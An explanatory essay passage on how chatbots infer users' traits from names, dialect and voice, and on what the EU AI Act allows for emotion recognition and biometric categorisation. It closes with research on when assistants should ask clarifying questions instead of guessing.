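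OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) examined how users' names affect ChatGPT's replies. It found that differences in the replies reflected a harmful stereotype in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in around 1% for some tasks with older models. In one example, asked for five simple projects for "ECE", the model suggested early childhood education projects to a user named Jessica and electrical and computer engineering projects to one named William.

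Dialect had a stronger effect in an experiment by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, published in *Nature* the same year. They gave models statements in African American English or standard American English and asked them to judge the speaker. In a hypothetical trial where the statement was the only evidence, the models convicted African American English speakers in about 69% of cases and standard American English speakers in about 62%. Models that described Black people favourably when asked directly still judged speakers of the dialect more harshly.

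The method is much older than chatbots. In the 1990s, the linguist John Baugh telephoned landlords near San Francisco and opened each call with the same sentence in one of three dialects. In mostly white areas, he got far fewer appointments when he used African American or Chicano English than when he used standard American English.

The language models in these text experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates don't describe current systems. The experiments still show what developers need to test, including replies to users who write in the varieties of English used in former colonies. A difference between replies can be justified, as with a warning that only insulin users need. A useful check is whether the chatbot could tell the user the reason for the difference. It could easily say that it added a warning because the user mentioned insulin, but no company would want it to say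 that it suggested childcare because the user's name is Jessica.

### What European Union law allows

The European Union's AI Act settles part of the entitlement question, at least for organisations that operate in the EU. Parliament and the member states amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed some of the rules. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 27 July as the date on which the changes took effect. The main rules on voices and faces now apply as follows:

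| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on using biometric data to infer race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | 2 August 2026 |
| Rules for emotion recognition as a high-risk use elsewhere | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |

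The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) did not change the date of the emotion ban. It added two bans that concern sexual images of people who haven't consented and of children, and both have applied since 2 December 2026.

#### At work and in education

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the European Commission's guidelines apply the ban on emotion recognition to hiring and admissions as well as offices and classrooms, and to pupils of any age. The Act justifies the ban by the limited reliability, specificity and generality of emotion recognition, the same weaknesses Barrett and colleagues found in the evidence on facial expressions. Employees and students are also in a weak position to object.

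The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. An employer's chatbot may therefore use what an employee types, but not how he sounds, to infer that he is upset. Pain and tiredness don't count as emotions, so a system may check whether a pilot is falling asleep. A system may also register that someone is whispering or has raised their voice, as long as it doesn't infer an emotion from this.

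The Commission interprets the exceptions for medical and safety reasons narrowly. Therapeutic uses need a certified medical device, and general monitoring for stress or burnout doesn't qualify. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing fraud doesn't count.

The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the ban covers a system that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber that also registers mood. This matters for general voice assistants, which can respond to distress even if nobody built them to detect it. A company that uses one at work would be safest to switch off responses based on inferred emotion and keep responses to what employees say about how they feel.

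#### Elsewhere

A call centre may track its customers' emotions by voice without breaking the EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*. It must make sure that the system doesn't also track its staff on those calls. From December 2027, such systems will have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, which include risk management and human oversight. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

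Data protection law can forbid uses of AI that the AI Act permits. In 2022, before the Act existed, the Hungarian data protection authority fined Budapest Bank for using AI to analyse emotions in recorded customer calls and ordered it to stop.

Since August, organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation have also had to tell the people exposed to it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that this applies to both live and recorded material, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. People who use the technology privately at home are exempt, as are systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crime.

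The duty may extend to a detector for children's voices. *Sistemi UI za biometrično kategorizacijo in prepoznavanje čustev*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists sorting people into age groups by their faces as an example of biometric categorisation, and a voice is biometric data too. But the Act exempts categorisation that is a strictly necessary part of another service, and a company might argue that child protection qualifies.

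The notice doesn't have to state the system's purpose. That is a serious gap by Nissenbaum's standard, because the wheezing applicant would learn that software was analysing her voice but not whether the result would affect her premium.

The Omnibus also helps developers test whether a chatbot's replies treat ethnic groups differently. This is hard to do without data on ethnicity, which EU law protects strictly. The amended Act lets providers and users of any AI system process such data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems had this permission under the Act.

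### Asking instead of inferring

Asking lets the user decide what to reveal and correct a wrong impression before it does any damage. But it takes time, and a clumsy question can be more intrusive than a guess. A model can learn what it needs by asking "Will you be driving tonight?" instead of "Have you been drinking?", which would insult a caller with cerebral palsy. Similarly, it can ask whether an adult will do the drilling without asking the caller's age. A short question about what "ECE" stands for would have worked equally well for Jessica and William.

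A question is worth asking only if some answer would change the reply. In the drill example with a 28% chance of a child, the best response without asking is a caution, with an expected loss of 11.9. If the caller's age were certain, the model would decline for a child and answer an adult, and the expected loss would be 0.28 × 2, or about 0.6. An honest answer therefore reduces the expected loss by about 11, far more than the loss of 4 that the question causes an adult. Without the signal, the same answer reduces it by only about 0.1, too little to justify asking.

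Models have tended to ask too little. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Omar Shaikh and colleagues compared human conversations with chatbot logs and found that the models were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification and sixteen times less likely to ask a follow-up question. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues gave 15 models the same instructions either all at once or in pieces over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces, largely because the models guessed the missing details early instead of asking, and then held on to their guesses.

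Training may be one reason models guess instead of asking. Developers often have people compare single replies, and a complete answer looks better than a question even if it rests on a wrong guess. Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi (2024) instead had annotators judge a reply by how the conversation would turn out, and models trained on those judgements asked more useful questions. Newer models may ask more than those of 2025 did.

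Users don't welcome every question. In *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023), Jie Zou and colleagues studied people searching for information. Good clarifying questions improved both their results and their satisfaction, but poor and even middling ones left them worse off than no questions at all. The study covered written searches. A bad question is probably worse with a voice assistant, since the user has to listen to all of it and answer aloud, possibly in front of other people.

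These experiments mostly involved missing task details, such as which of two meanings a user had in mind. They provide little evidence of how people react when a machine asks about something it has noticed in their voice. *Hear2Act* comes closest, but its simulated customers always explained their hesitation when asked. A real customer who sounds hesitant because she can't afford the flight may prefer not to say so. An assistant can spare her the explanation by asking, "Would you like to see some other options?"
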